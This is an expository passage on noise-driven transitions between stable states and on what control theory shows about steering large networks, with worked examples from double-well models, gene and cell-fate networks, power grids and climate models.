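When a system has an energy function, the most likely path uphill is the downhill path in reverse, so the most likely route from one state to another is also the most likely route back. Without an energy function, the two routes can differ. The velocity f then has one part that runs downhill on the quasipotential and another that circulates along its contours. The most likely path uphill reverses the downhill part but keeps the circulating part.

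Yan illustrates this with a slightly modified version of a model by the physicists Robert Maier and Daniel Stein:

dx/dt = x − x³ − (β + 1)xy²

dy/dt = −(1 + x²)y

Both equations also have a noise term. On the line y = 0, the system is the level double well, with stable states at x = −1 and +1. The parameter β sets the strength of the circulation, and an energy function exists only at β = 0. The straight route over the hilltop has an action of 0.25 for every β, and until β reaches 3 this is the least action of any route in either direction. Above 3, a curved route to the hilltop has a lower action, so the system climbs along the curve and then descends along the straight line. On the way back it does the same from the other side, so the outward and return routes form a loop.

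Between β = 0 and β = 3, the two routes coincide even though no energy function exists, so seeing the same route in both directions doesn't show that there is one. Different routes are stronger evidence that there isn't one. *Switching path distribution in multi-dimensional systems* (2008) reports data from a driven oscillator whose path up to the saddle (the pass between the basins) differed from its path down.

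A transition and its reverse can follow different kinds of path. Yan also describes a model of self-propelled particles that can either spread out evenly or separate into dense and dilute regions. When the particles separate, they form a single domain, which then grows. When they mix again, the domain splits in two, and the halves drift apart and dissolve. Running the original steps backwards would therefore not be the easiest way to reverse such a change.

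### Three routes to a transition

Noise is only one of the ways in which a system can leave a stable state. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three routes:

- Bifurcation-induced tipping happens when a change in conditions destroys the stable state, as when h passes 0.385 in the double well.
- In noise-induced tipping, fluctuations carry the system out of a state that still exists.
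- Rate-induced tipping happens when the stable state moves faster than the system can follow.

The last is the least familiar. It is like a marble in a bowl that someone slides across a table. If the bowl moves slowly, the marble lags slightly but stays near the bottom. If the bowl moves fast enough, the marble goes over the rim, even though the bowl's shape hasn't changed.

Ashwin and colleagues give a simple example, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, in which μ is a positive constant and the outside condition λ rises at a steady rate r. For any fixed λ, there is a stable state at x = −λ − √μ. To follow it as it moves, let y = x + λ, which gives

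dy/dt = y² − μ + r.

If r is less than μ, y can settle at −√(μ − r), and the system trails the moving state at a constant distance. If r is greater than μ, the right-hand side is always positive and y grows without limit. With μ = 1, the system can keep up when λ rises at a rate of 0.9 but not at 1.1. A controller who tests only whether the final value of λ is safe would miss this danger.

All three routes can occur in one system. Ashwin and colleagues showed this in a climate model whose only variable is the average surface temperature of the ocean. The model includes a feedback in which a colder planet has more ice and reflects more sunlight. When they dimmed the sun each year by 0.04% of its original strength, the warm state eventually disappeared and the temperature collapsed. In another run, noise tipped the model while every parameter stayed constant. In a third, they moved the parameters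 that govern reflection from one set of values to another without ever eliminating the warm state. The temperature recovered when the rate of this change was 0.18 per year, but not when it was 0.19.

The routes can also combine. If conditions move slowly towards a threshold, noise has more time to act before they reach it. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) compares the amplitude of the noise with √ε, where ε is the speed of the outside change relative to the system's own speed. The system will very probably jump before the threshold if the amplitude is much larger than √ε, and is very unlikely to do so if it is much smaller. In the double well at D = 0.025, the average wait in the left hollow is already down to about 150 units at h = 0.2, so a controller who takes 10,000 units to raise h to 0.385 should expect the ball to escape long before the end.

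### Critical slowing down

A controller would like some warning before a transition. The ball's average position gives little, but its fluctuations can give more. Near the bottom of a hollow, V is approximately rx²/2, where x is now the distance from the bottom and r is the curvature. The equation becomes

dX = −rX dt + √(2D) dW.

Without noise, a displacement shrinks as exp(−rt), so r is the rate at which the system returns to its stable state. As the system approaches a saddle-node bifurcation, the hollow flattens and r falls to zero, so recovery becomes slower and slower, an effect called critical slowing down.

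An observer can detect a change in the recovery rate r without disturbing the system. In a short time dt, the pull towards the stable state reduces the variance of the displacement X by 2r × variance × dt, while noise adds 2D dt. In a steady state the two cancel, so the variance is D/r. The observer can also compare each reading with the previous one. Over an interval dt, a displacement is multiplied on average by exp(−r dt), which is also the lag-one autocorrelation of the readings.

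If r falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold, and the autocorrelation between readings one time unit apart rises from e⁻¹, or 0.37, to e⁻⁰·¹, or 0.90. Ecologists and climate scientists look for both changes in real records.

The signals measure the curvature at the bottom of the hollow, whereas the risk of escape depends mainly on the height of the barrier. In the left hollow of the double well, with D = 0.025 and one reading per unit of time, these formulas give:

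| Tilt h | Return rate r | Variance | Autocorrelation | Climb out | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.0125 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 98,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | 0.0149 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 2,700 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.0190 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 150 |

As h rises from 0 to 0.1, the average wait becomes 36 times shorter, but the variance rises by only 19%. An observer with thirty independent readings can estimate a variance only to within about 26%, and so would probably miss the change. The return rate doesn't fall to 0.19 until h reaches 0.38, and with this much noise the ball would almost always have escaped by then. The warning is clearest when the noise is very weak and conditions change slowly.

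The signals can even reverse, with variance and autocorrelation falling as a transition becomes more likely. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) shows how this can happen when a basin becomes narrower and steeper as conditions change. For example, if the basin becomes half as wide and twice as curved, the variance halves. The height of the barrier also halves, because it is proportional to curvature times the square of width. If the barrier was initially ten times D, the average wait before escape becomes more than a hundred times shorter.

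### No warning of a purely noise-driven escape

If conditions stay constant and only noise drives the system out, the landscape doesn't change before the escape. The return rate is therefore constant, and the variance stays at D/r and the autocorrelation at exp(−r dt) for as long as the ball remains in its hollow. The waiting time is memoryless, so the time already elapsed gives no warning either. Ashwin and colleagues describe noise-induced tipping as intrinsically unpredictable. They add that rate-induced tipping needs no loss of stability either, so there is no reason to assume that variance and autocorrelation will give warning of it.

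The ecologist John Drake observed a statistical pattern in records that end in a purely random transition, and argued that it could be used to forecast such transitions. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) attributes the pattern to the way the records were chosen. In simulations, the same pattern appeared before any sufficiently large excursion, even in a system with only one stable state, where no transition was possible. Similarly, someone who studies only gamblers who have just reached a record balance will find that their balances had been rising, but this doesn't help predict which of today's gamblers will win.

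The final climb is visible in the data, since the ball has to pass through the points between the bottom and the top. But the climb is brief compared with the wait before it, and most climbs that reach halfway fall back. A controller who watches continuously and can react during the climb could still push the ball back. This would be correction rather than forecasting, and it would require much faster action than a warning based on slow changes in r would.

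Someone who knows the barrier and the noise can calculate the probability of escape without knowing when a particular system will escape. At D = 0.025, for example, the probability of escape within the next 1,000 time units is about 1%.

### One-way switching in networks

Noise can move a system around a fixed landscape, but in a network the amount of noise can also determine which states are stable. In *Noise-Induced Polarization Switch in Single and Multiplex Complex Networks*, Haerter, Díaz-Guilera and Serrano (2016) simulated networks of at least 5,000 nodes. Each node is in one of two extreme states, u and w, or a middle state, v, which could represent political positions. At each update, a randomly chosen node takes a random step with probability ε and otherwise responds to a randomly chosen neighbour. The random steps favour neither extreme, but in the responses, moves between u and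 v succeed with probability 0.2 and moves between w and v with probability 1.

When each node had three neighbours and ε was below about 0.04, the network could remain mostly in u or mostly in w, depending on where it started. As ε rose further, a network that had started in u switched abruptly to w, and it did not return to u when ε was lowered again.

This switch does not occur in a very large network where every node is connected to every other. There, more noise weakens whichever extreme dominates until all three states are equally common. Sparse networks behave differently because neighbours tend to share the same state, so averages over the whole network do not describe what a typical node encounters. Haerter and colleagues found the switch in several kinds of sparse network, but it weakened and then disappeared when they coupled the network strongly enough to a second one with the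 opposite preference.

This is closer to bifurcation-induced tipping than to Kramers' escape, with the noise level as the control parameter. A controller can move the network from u to w by temporarily increasing undirected noise, but can't use the same method to move it from w to u.

### Conditions for the theory to apply

Kramers' formula and the Freidlin-Wentzell theory rest on three main assumptions, and each can fail in an adaptive system.

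The standard theory assumes weak noise, in the form of many small kicks. Nolting and Abbott point out that a large shock, such as a massive pulse of phosphorus from farmland into a lake, can move the system a long way at once, without it gradually crossing the barriers in between. The theory also assumes that each kick is independent of the last, although *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) extends it to forcing that is chaotic and fast. Even small, independent kicks can be strong enough that the system does not usually follow the path the theory identifies as most likely. A slightly harder route may have so many variations that the system takes one of them more often than it takes the easiest route. Yan cites simulations of a fluid between two moving plates in which the transition to turbulence does not follow the path the theory identifies.

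The landscape also has to stay fixed, or change slowly compared with the wait. An average wait of 98,000 units is not a useful estimate if the members of the system revise their rules every thousand. Nolting and Abbott cite an invasive species that changes the landscape by altering how phosphorus cycles through a lake. They consider a changing landscape with continuing noise difficult to analyse with their methods.

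Finally, these calculations require the system's equations. Wang, Lai and Grebogi (2017), in *Data Based Identification and Prediction of Nonlinear and Complex Dynamical Systems*, note that both the structure of a network and the behaviour of its nodes are often unknown, and that researchers may have only limited measurements from which to infer them. Small errors in the estimated barrier can greatly change the predicted wait, because the wait grows exponentially with the barrier. If the true barrier is ten times D, an estimate that is 10% too high makes the predicted wait 2.7 times too long, and one that is 30% too high makes it 20 times too long. Estimates with errors of this size can still show which of two states is harder to leave, provided that their barriers differ by more than the error.

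## What control theory proves about steering large systems

Control theory, a branch of engineering and mathematics, studies what a controller can achieve with a given set of inputs and measurements. People cite its theorems to argue both that large systems are uncontrollable and that a few well-placed people could control them. Both conclusions depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

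In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described regulation as a contest. A disturbance arrives, a regulator responds, and the two together determine the outcome. Ashby's term "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities, usually on a logarithmic scale, so that 16 possibilities are 4 bits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states his law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

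where V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) that of the disturbances and V(R) that of the regulator's responses. K is the variety that passive buffering removes, as thick walls do when they even out the temperature of a house.

Ashby's law of requisite variety follows from counting. Suppose there are 16 possible disturbances and no buffering, so that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. A regulator with four responses must use at least one of them for four or more disturbances, which lead to at least four outcomes. In bits, the variety of the disturbances is 4 and that of the responses is 2, so the variety of the outcomes is at least 4 − 2 = 2. To guarantee a single outcome, the regulator needs 16 responses. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* describes the law as "a very simple theorem of information theory" with profound consequences.

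*Law of Requisite Variety*, a shorter entry on the same site, Principia Cybernetica Web, gives a popular, stronger version in which the regulator needs at least as much variety as "the system being regulated". Taken literally, this means people can't control anything that has more states than they do.

Ashby's law of requisite variety counts the disturbances that would spoil the chosen outcome, so the variety a regulator needs depends on the goal as well as the system. A greenhouse contains about 10²⁷ molecules of air, but a gardener who wants to keep the temperature between 18 and 25 °C can ignore how they are arranged. If the weather can be cold, mild or hot, three responses may be enough, namely heating, doing nothing and opening the vents. If the gardener also wants to control the humidity, and the air can be dry, normal or damp in any weather, there are nine combinations to handle. The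 gardener would need an astronomical number of responses only if the goal were to control the position of every molecule.

The law mainly limits how well a controller can hold a system in a given state. It sets a minimum requirement, and meeting it doesn't guarantee success. A heater with three settings, for example, can't cool a room in a heatwave. The popular version of the law is more plausible when a system adapts to its controller, because new disturbances can then keep appearing.

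### How much feedback can add

A regulator with enough responses still has to know which one to use. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated how much this knowledge is worth. They measured uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state. Open-loop control means acting without looking, and closed-loop control, or feedback, means measuring first. Their bound is

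ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I.

Here ΔH(closed) is the uncertainty that a controller can remove with feedback, ΔH(open) is the most that any action can remove without feedback, and I is the information that the measurement gives about the state. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty.

Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The controller can leave it or turn it over. A controller who can't see the coin can't reduce the uncertainty with either action, so ΔH(open) is zero. A controller who always reads the coin correctly can make sure it shows heads, which removes the whole bit. If the reading is right only 90% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits of information. The coin then ends up heads 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Feedback has removed 0.53 bits, the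 most the bound allows.

The ball in the double well may also be equally likely to be on the left or the right, but tilting the track far enough to the right and levelling it again leaves the ball on the right in either case. This removes 1 bit of uncertainty without any measurement. Turning a coin over can't do this, because heads and tails still lead to different results. Where an action brings different starting points to the same stable state, a controller can reach that state while knowing very little about where the system started.

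The bound holds because the average uncertainty remaining after the measurement is H − I, and the controller then applies one action, which can remove at most ΔH(open). The final uncertainty is therefore at least H − I − ΔH(open).

This argument requires ΔH(open) to be the largest reduction over all starting distributions, as Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, specifies. Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of four states, and a controller has two actions. One sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 alone. The other sends 3 and 4 to state 1, and moves 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Used blindly, either action removes half a bit. A controller who knows which pair the system is in has 1 bit of information and can always bring it to state 1, removing 2 bits. This is 1.5 bits more than either action removes blindly,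 but it is within the bound, because the first action removes a full bit when the system is equally likely to be in state 1 or 2.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the bound for a single round of measurement and action. A controller who repeats the process gains new information each time, which is essential in a chaotic system. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, in which each value x leads to rx(1 − x). On its chaotic settings, small differences in x grow. If these differences double at every step even on the available setting where they grow most slowly, the controller needs at least 1 bit of new information per step to stop the uncertainty in x from growing. To hold x within a window 0.01 wide, for example, the controller would need measurements accurate to within 0.005.

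This limit on holding a system steady applies to every system, linear or not, so it isn't just a worst case. Low uncertainty is necessary for control but not sufficient, since a system that is certain to be in the wrong state also has zero entropy. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) cites an extension of the bound to more general measures of cost.

### Driver nodes in a linear network

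Neither of these results shows which parts of a large system a controller has to influence. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, addressed this question for networks with linear dynamics:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

The list x contains the state of each of the N nodes, A contains the strength of each link, u contains the controller's signals, and B shows which nodes receive them. The system is controllable if some choice of signals can take it from any state to any other in finite time.

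The engineer Rudolf Kalman found an exact test for controllability in the 1960s. The signals push the system immediately in the directions given by B. Their effects arrive in the directions given by AB after one link, A²B after two links, and so on up to Aᴺ⁻¹B. The system is controllable if and only if these directions together span all N dimensions.

Researchers rarely know the strengths of all the links in a real network, but in 1974 the engineer Ching-Tai Lin showed that the wiring alone is often enough to tell whether the network is controllable. If one choice of non-zero strengths makes a network controllable, almost every other choice does too, and the network is called structurally controllable.

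Liu and colleagues then proved how many separate signals it takes to control a network. They used its maximum matching, the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Each node that no link in this set points to is a driver node and needs its own signal. If the network has N nodes and the matching contains M links, there are N − M driver nodes, or one if M equals N.

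A network of five nodes is small enough to work out by hand. Node 1 influences nodes 2 and 3, both of these influence node 4, and node 4 influences node 5. The links are

1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→4, 4→5.

The matching can contain only one of 1→2 and 1→3, because both start at node 1, and only one of 2→4 and 3→4, because both end at node 4. The largest possible matching therefore has three links, for example 1→2, 2→4 and 4→5. None of these links points to node 1 or node 3, so these are the two driver nodes.

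A signal to node 1 isn't enough. If the links from node 1 to nodes 2 and 3 have strengths a and b, then dx₂/dt = ax₁ and dx₃/dt = bx₁, so bx₂ − ax₃ never changes, whatever the controller does to node 1. A second signal, sent to node 3, solves the problem. So does a new link from node 5 to node 3, because the matching 1→2, 2→4, 4→5, 5→3 then leaves node 1 as the only node that needs a signal.

Liu and colleagues applied this method to a wide range of real networks. Some of their results are:

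| Network | Nodes | Share that are driver nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Trust among college students | 32 | 18.8% |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 16.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

The number of driver nodes depended mainly on how many incoming and outgoing links each node had. It hardly changed when Liu and colleagues rewired the networks at random but kept each node's incoming and outgoing link counts the same. When they randomised the links completely, the share of driver nodes in the yeast network fell to 8.3%. Driver nodes tended not to be hubs, the nodes with the most links.

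Liu and colleagues suggested that a few individuals could in principle control some social networks completely, whereas complete control of gene regulation would require independent control of about 80% of the nodes. But complete control means being able to produce every combination of values, including unwanted ones. In their review *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2016), Liu and Barabási note that controlling a system within a restricted set of states requires independent control of fewer nodes. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that a cell is hard to move from one of its usual states to another.

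### The dynamics of single nodes

*Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) accepts the mathematics but disputes the model's assumption that a node's state never changes by itself unless the network data include a link from the node to itself. But proteins degrade, animals die and neurons return to their resting activity. Adding a decay term −pᵢxᵢ to each node has the same effect as giving each node a link to itself. These self-links form a matching that covers every node, so a single signal is enough to control any network.

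The same signal may have to reach many nodes, so the number of independent signals can be very different from the number of nodes that receive them, as *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) emphasises. Cowan and colleagues proved that the signal only has to enter at the smallest set of nodes from which links lead to all the others. In the five-node network, that set is node 1.

With decay, nodes 2 and 3 no longer have to change in fixed proportion. If node 3 decays faster than node 2, an earlier push from node 1 still affects node 2 after it has mostly faded from node 3, so the controller can steer the two separately by timing its pushes. If both decay at the same rate, the controller still has no influence on bx₂ − ax₃, which shrinks to zero. Liu and Barabási reply that if every node decays at the same rate, the number of driver nodes is exactly what it was without decay.

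Real decay rates usually differ, but not greatly. When the difference is small, halving it roughly doubles the size of the signal that the controller needs to separate the two nodes. Cowan and colleagues call such a system "almost uncontrollable" and recommend treating it as uncontrollable in practice. They conclude that one signal is enough, but they consider this result unreasonable for real networks, though true, and see that as a reason not to rely on structural controllability.

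They also object that a linear network without decay or self-links doesn't always return to rest after a small disturbance, so for most of the networks in the original study, the model leaves out the stability of the real system. This objection matters especially for systems with stable states.

Cowan and colleagues also point out that it may be impossible to hold a controllable system in a chosen state. Suppose that nodes 2 and 3 decay at rates 1 and 2, and that both links from node 1 have strength 1. In theory, a single signal to node 1 can bring the system to x₂ = x₃ = 1. But when x₂ and x₃ are constant, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₁/2, so they can't both stay at 1. To hold several quantities at independently chosen values, a controller needs at least as many independent signals as there are quantities.

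### Detours and the cost of control

Even when a suitable control signal exists, computing it may be impossible in practice. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, tested this on simulated linear networks that could all, in theory, be controlled from a single node. They computed the signal that would take each network to its target with the least effort, and counted it as a success if the computed path ended within 10⁻⁶ of the target. The calculation always failed when they applied the signal to only a small share of the nodes. It almost always succeeded once that share passed around 20%, and the shift from failure to success was sharper in larger networks.

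The failures came from rounding errors. The calculation inverts a matrix called the controllability Gramian, which describes how far a given effort can move the system in each direction. With few driver nodes, some directions are so hard to reach that the computer can barely distinguish them from unreachable ones. More precise arithmetic doesn't help much, because the problem grows exponentially as the number of driver nodes falls. Choosing hubs as driver nodes also made almost no difference.

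The paths were also extremely long, averaging about 100,000 in Sun and Motter's networks of 100 nodes with 15 driven, although the target was only 0.01 away. To get a car travelling forwards at 50 km/h to a point one metre behind it at the same speed, for example, the driver has to brake, reverse well past the point and accelerate again. Halving the distance hardly shortens this detour. Similarly, a node that the controller doesn't drive directly changes only in response to its neighbours, so the controller may first have to change the neighbours' states completely. A controller who corrects errors along the way may cope better with rounding, but still has to take a detour.

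Effort grows just as steeply. Researchers usually define "control energy" as the square of the signals added up over time, even where it isn't physical energy. Liu and Barabási report that when a controller drives one node, the energy for the most expensive change grows roughly as eᴺ. With N_D driver nodes, it grows as e^(N/N_D). Ignoring constant factors, this gives for a network of 100 nodes:

| Driver nodes | e^(N/N_D) |
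|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 5 | 500 million |
| 10 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 150 |

These are limits on reaching a state, and the energy figures are for the worst case, the direction of change that requires the most energy. Other changes to the same network may require little. The limits still undermine the idea that one person could steer a large society to any state they chose, even if the linear model were accurate.

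Some networks are easier to control because inputs have mostly local effects. *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (Motter, 2022) describes methods that use this property to choose driver nodes in large networks, including those with nonlinear dynamics. The examples include a power grid and an epidemic that spreads through air travel.

### Feedback vertex sets

Apart from special cases, a linear model has only one resting point, so it can't represent a choice between several stable states. It can approximate a nonlinear system near one of those states, and Liu and colleagues present linear analysis as a first step towards nonlinear control. But as Sun and Motter point out, the long detours involved in steering a system can take it out of the region where the approximation is valid.

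Another approach is to steer a system only into the stable states it already has, rather than into any possible state. It uses a feedback vertex set, which is a group of nodes whose removal would break every feedback loop in the network. In 2013 the mathematicians Bernold Fiedler and Atsushi Mochizuki, with colleagues, proved that these nodes determine the long-run behaviour of a broad class of nonlinear networks. *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016) applies this result to control.

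The five-node network with the added link from 5 to 3 has a single loop, 3→4→5→3, so node 4 alone is a feedback vertex set. Suppose that the network is nonlinear and has two stable states. The controller forces node 4 to the value it has in the desired state and keeps it there:

- Node 1 has no inputs, so it settles at a value that is the same in both stable states.
- Node 2 receives input only from node 1, and node 5 only from node 4, so both settle at their values in the desired state.
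- Node 3 receives input from nodes 1 and 5, and then settles too.

The whole network is now in the desired state. If the controller releases node 4, it stays there, because that state is stable.

To do this, the controller needs to know the wiring and the value of node 4 in the desired state, but not the strengths of the links or the exact equations. Someone could learn node 4's value by observing the system in that state. The method assumes that the network's variables stay within bounds and that every node settles at a single value when its inputs are fixed. A node that reinforces its own state, like the ball in the double well, forms a loop by itself, so it has to be in the set. If outside conditions affect the nodes that have no inputs, the controller may have to set those nodes as well.

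The two approaches can give very different answers. Suppose a hub has links to and from each of 99 other nodes, and all 100 nodes decay at the same rate. A maximum matching contains only two links, one out of the hub and one into it, so complete linear control requires 98 driver nodes. But forcing the hub alone breaks every loop, which is enough to choose between the system's stable states. If all 100 nodes influence one another directly, however, breaking every loop requires forcing 99 of them.

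These numbers are also worst cases, because controlling that many nodes is guaranteed to work for every set of equations that fits the wiring. A particular system may need fewer, and a brief push into the target state's basin of attraction may work without forcing any node permanently. The guarantee covers only stable states that already exist, and fluctuations can still move the system out of the target state later.

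### Undecidable long-run behaviour

The controller in the last example knew the network's stable states, but for some systems with very simple rules, no general method can predict the long-run outcome. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

The Game of Life has the same problem because its patterns can work as a computer. Gliders carry signals, and collisions between them perform logical operations. For any program, someone could build a starting pattern that sends a glider into a particular empty region only if the program stops. A method that could predict whether the glider arrives, for every such pattern, would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

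Similar results apply to cellular automata in general, the class of grid systems that includes the Game of Life. In 1992 the mathematician Jarkko Kari proved that no algorithm can determine, for every rule on a row of cells, whether all starting patterns end in the same uniform state. A designer who wants to know whether one basin of attraction covers every starting state is asking much the same question.

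These theorems rule out a method that gives the right answer for every pattern on an unlimited grid. On a finite board, the system must eventually repeat itself, so a long enough simulation always gives the answer. That simulation may be impractically long, since even a 15-by-15 board has about 5 × 10⁶⁷ possible arrangements. But the theorems don't imply that a typical pattern is hard to predict, and many patterns die out or start repeating quickly.

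Undecidability limits prediction, but a controller may not need to predict a system's behavior to bring it to a state or hold it there. For example, someone who can switch off any cell in the Game of Life can clear the board whatever pattern is on it, and the board then stays empty.

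## Computer models of steering between stable states

To move a system into one of its existing stable states, a controller only has to get it into that state's basin of attraction. But in a network of a hundred nodes, the edge of a basin is a complicated surface in a hundred or more dimensions, and nobody has a practical general method for mapping it. Researchers have used computer models to develop steering methods that don't need such a map. Some push the system once, and others change its parameters so that it moves without a push.

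### A single push into the target's basin

Cornelius, Kath and Motter (2013), in *Realistic Control of Network Dynamics*, suggest that many large failures happen because a network settles into a bad state while good ones still exist. A damaged power grid, for example, may still have a stable state without a blackout but be unable to reach it unaided. They therefore look for a "compensatory perturbation", a one-time change to some of the nodes that sends the network to a chosen stable state.

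Practical constraints allow the controller to put the system directly into only some of its possible states. For example, a drug may reduce a gene's activity but not raise it, and removing animals from an ecosystem is easier than adding them. A compensatory perturbation exists if and only if at least one of the states the controller can put the system into directly lies in the target's basin. The target itself need not be one of them.

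So a push away from the target sometimes works. It can work for a ball with momentum and only light friction (a coefficient of 0.1), though not for one in thick syrup. Suppose the ball rests at −1 on the level track, the target is +1, and the controller can only move the ball further left. If the controller releases it at −1.3, it rolls back and eventually stops at −1 again. If the controller releases it at −1.5, it starts high enough to roll through the left hollow and over the hilltop, and friction then traps it on the right. Cornelius and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with a similar particle.

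In a large network, their search for a suitable push has four steps:

1. Simulate the network from its present state and find the moment when it comes closest to the target.
2. Calculate how small changes to the starting state would affect the network at that moment. For small changes the relationship is linear, so one matrix M covers them all: change at closest approach = M × change at the start.
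3. Among the small changes that the constraints allow, choose the one that brings the closest approach nearest to the target.
4. Add this change to the starting state and run a long simulation. If the network reaches the target, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

All of this happens in the computer, and the controller then applies the sum of the small changes as a single push. Each change has a maximum size, which keeps the linear calculation accurate, and a minimum size, which keeps the search moving even when it has to move away from the target for a while. The search can pass through other basins on the way. The computing time grows roughly as n^2.5, where n is the number of variables, so ten times as many variables take about 300 times as long. The time needed to map a basin point by point grows exponentially with n.

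### Tests on genes, leukaemia cells and a power grid

Cornelius and colleagues tried the search on several models, with these results:

| Model | What the push could change | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Random gene networks of 10 to 100 nodes | Gene activity, downwards only | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| Pre-cancerous states of a T cell | 31 of the 60 nodes | 6,731 of 10,000 |
| Faults that desynchronise a power grid | Generator frequencies | 27 of 43 |

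Each node in the gene networks is a circuit of two genes with three stable states, one for a stem cell and two for specialised cell types, so a network of N nodes has 3ᴺ stable states. The links between nodes were weak enough to guarantee that a suitable push existed. The perfect score therefore shows that the search finds a solution in networks of this kind when one exists.

The T-cell model describes the signals that make an immune cell die once it has done its job. In one form of leukaemia these cells survive, and the target was the normal state, in which they die. The search could use all 31 accessible nodes but needed only 3.4 on average. Two of them, Fas and FasT, were sufficient by themselves in over 13% of cases. Some successful pushes moved nodes towards their activity in the cancer state, which few people would think to try from a diagram of the network.

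The power grid model is a simplified version of New England's grid, with ten generators that have to stay synchronized. Of 92 possible short circuits, 43 made the generators lose synchrony. In one of these cases, setting every generator to the target frequency only delayed the failure, because their phases were still wrong. The search found a set of unequal frequencies that restored synchrony. In the 16 cases where the search found no solution, simple resets failed too, and Cornelius and colleagues suggest that control may have been impossible there. The failed resets are weak evidence for this, since they are a cruder method and could fail even if a solution existed.

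A system that cannot be steered to an exact target state may still reach a similar one. Cornelius and colleagues also simulated a memory network of 64 oscillators that stored the letters of the word "NETWORK" as stable patterns. They tried to turn each letter into the next by changing only the oscillators for "off" pixels. In all six cases the network settled into the next letter or a pattern that differed from it by a few pixels.

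A controller can also use more than one push. In an earlier version of this work, *Controlling Complex Networks with Compensatory Perturbations*, Cornelius, Kath and Motter (2011) describe a cell of one specialised type in which the gene that characterises the other type is almost inactive. A controller who can only reduce gene activity can't convert this cell directly. But reducing the dominant gene's activity can send the cell to the stem-cell state, where both genes become active again. A second push can then take it to the other type.

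### Changing the barriers

Sometimes a controller cannot push the system but can change its parameters, such as the strength of a signal between cells. Fluctuations can then move the system to another stable state, as they move the ball on a tilted track. Wells, Kath and Motter (2015), in *Control of Stochastic and Induced Switching in Biophysical Networks*, developed a method called optimal least action control, which finds the equivalent of a tilt in systems with many parameters and no energy function.

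For each pair of stable states, the computer adjusts a path between them to minimize its Freidlin-Wentzell action, which measures how unlikely noise is to carry the system along that path. The transition rate is roughly proportional to exp(−S/ε), where S is the minimum action and ε is the variance of the noise. The rates between all the states determine how much time the system spends in each state in the long run. The program then repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that most improves a chosen quantity, such as the share of time in the target state, and recalculates the rates after each change.

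Wells and colleagues first applied this method to a model of cells in the worm *C. elegans* that can take one of three fates, depending partly on two signals, EGF and Notch. With both signals at 0.1, the three fates had similar long-run shares. To favour the first fate, the method raised EGF to 0.24 and lowered Notch to 0.01, and the long-run share of that fate rose about threefold. All three states had to remain stable, so the share rose because the barriers to entering the target state became lower while the barrier to leaving it stayed high. Experiments on worms had already shown that strong EGF and weak Notch signals favour this fate, which supports the direction of the change but not the threefold figure.

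A larger model has ten genes and five stable states, three representing types of pancreas cell and two that are intermediate. The target was the beta cell, which produces insulin. Changing three genes raised the long-run share of beta cells from less than 1% to more than 99%. In the altered system, delta cells turned into beta cells directly, but alpha cells almost always went through an intermediate state first.

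An indirect route can be faster because two low climbs may take much less time than a single high one. Ignoring constant factors and steps back, two climbs of 5ε take about 2e⁵, or 300 units of time, while one climb of 10ε takes about e¹⁰, or 22,000. In the altered worm model, going from the third fate to the second through the first was about a hundred times faster than going directly. Wells and colleagues point out that a patient whose cells took an indirect route might get worse before getting better.

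Long-run shares don't show how long the change will take. Wells and colleagues estimate that a cell with no barrier to cross changes state in about a week. A climb of 3ε then takes e³ weeks, or about 20, which they consider a reasonable upper limit for a treatment. By the same formula, a climb of 10ε would take more than 400 years.

If the wait is too long, the controller can keep changing the parameters until the barrier and the unwanted state disappear. Wells and colleagues did this in a model of cell death with 22 genes and 42 adjustable parameters. They wanted to eliminate a state in which cancer cells survive, while limiting how much easier it became for healthy cells to die. The method succeeded for all six simulated types of cancer cell. It changed about five parameters on average when the total amount of change was limited, and 40 or more when it was not. The activity of several genes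 did not change until the cancer state disappeared, so a doctor who monitored only those genes would see no progress before then. Other genes responded earlier and would be more useful to monitor.

### Temporary changes and attractor networks

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Control and controllability of nonlinear dynamical networks*, consider it unrealistic to set the activity of genes directly, as a compensatory perturbation would. Instead, they temporarily change the strengths of interactions, which drugs can alter. The controller changes a parameter until the current stable state disappears, waits for the system to enter the basin that the target state has at the parameter's original value, and then restores that value. Raising h past 0.385 and then returning it to zero moves the ball between stable states in the same way.

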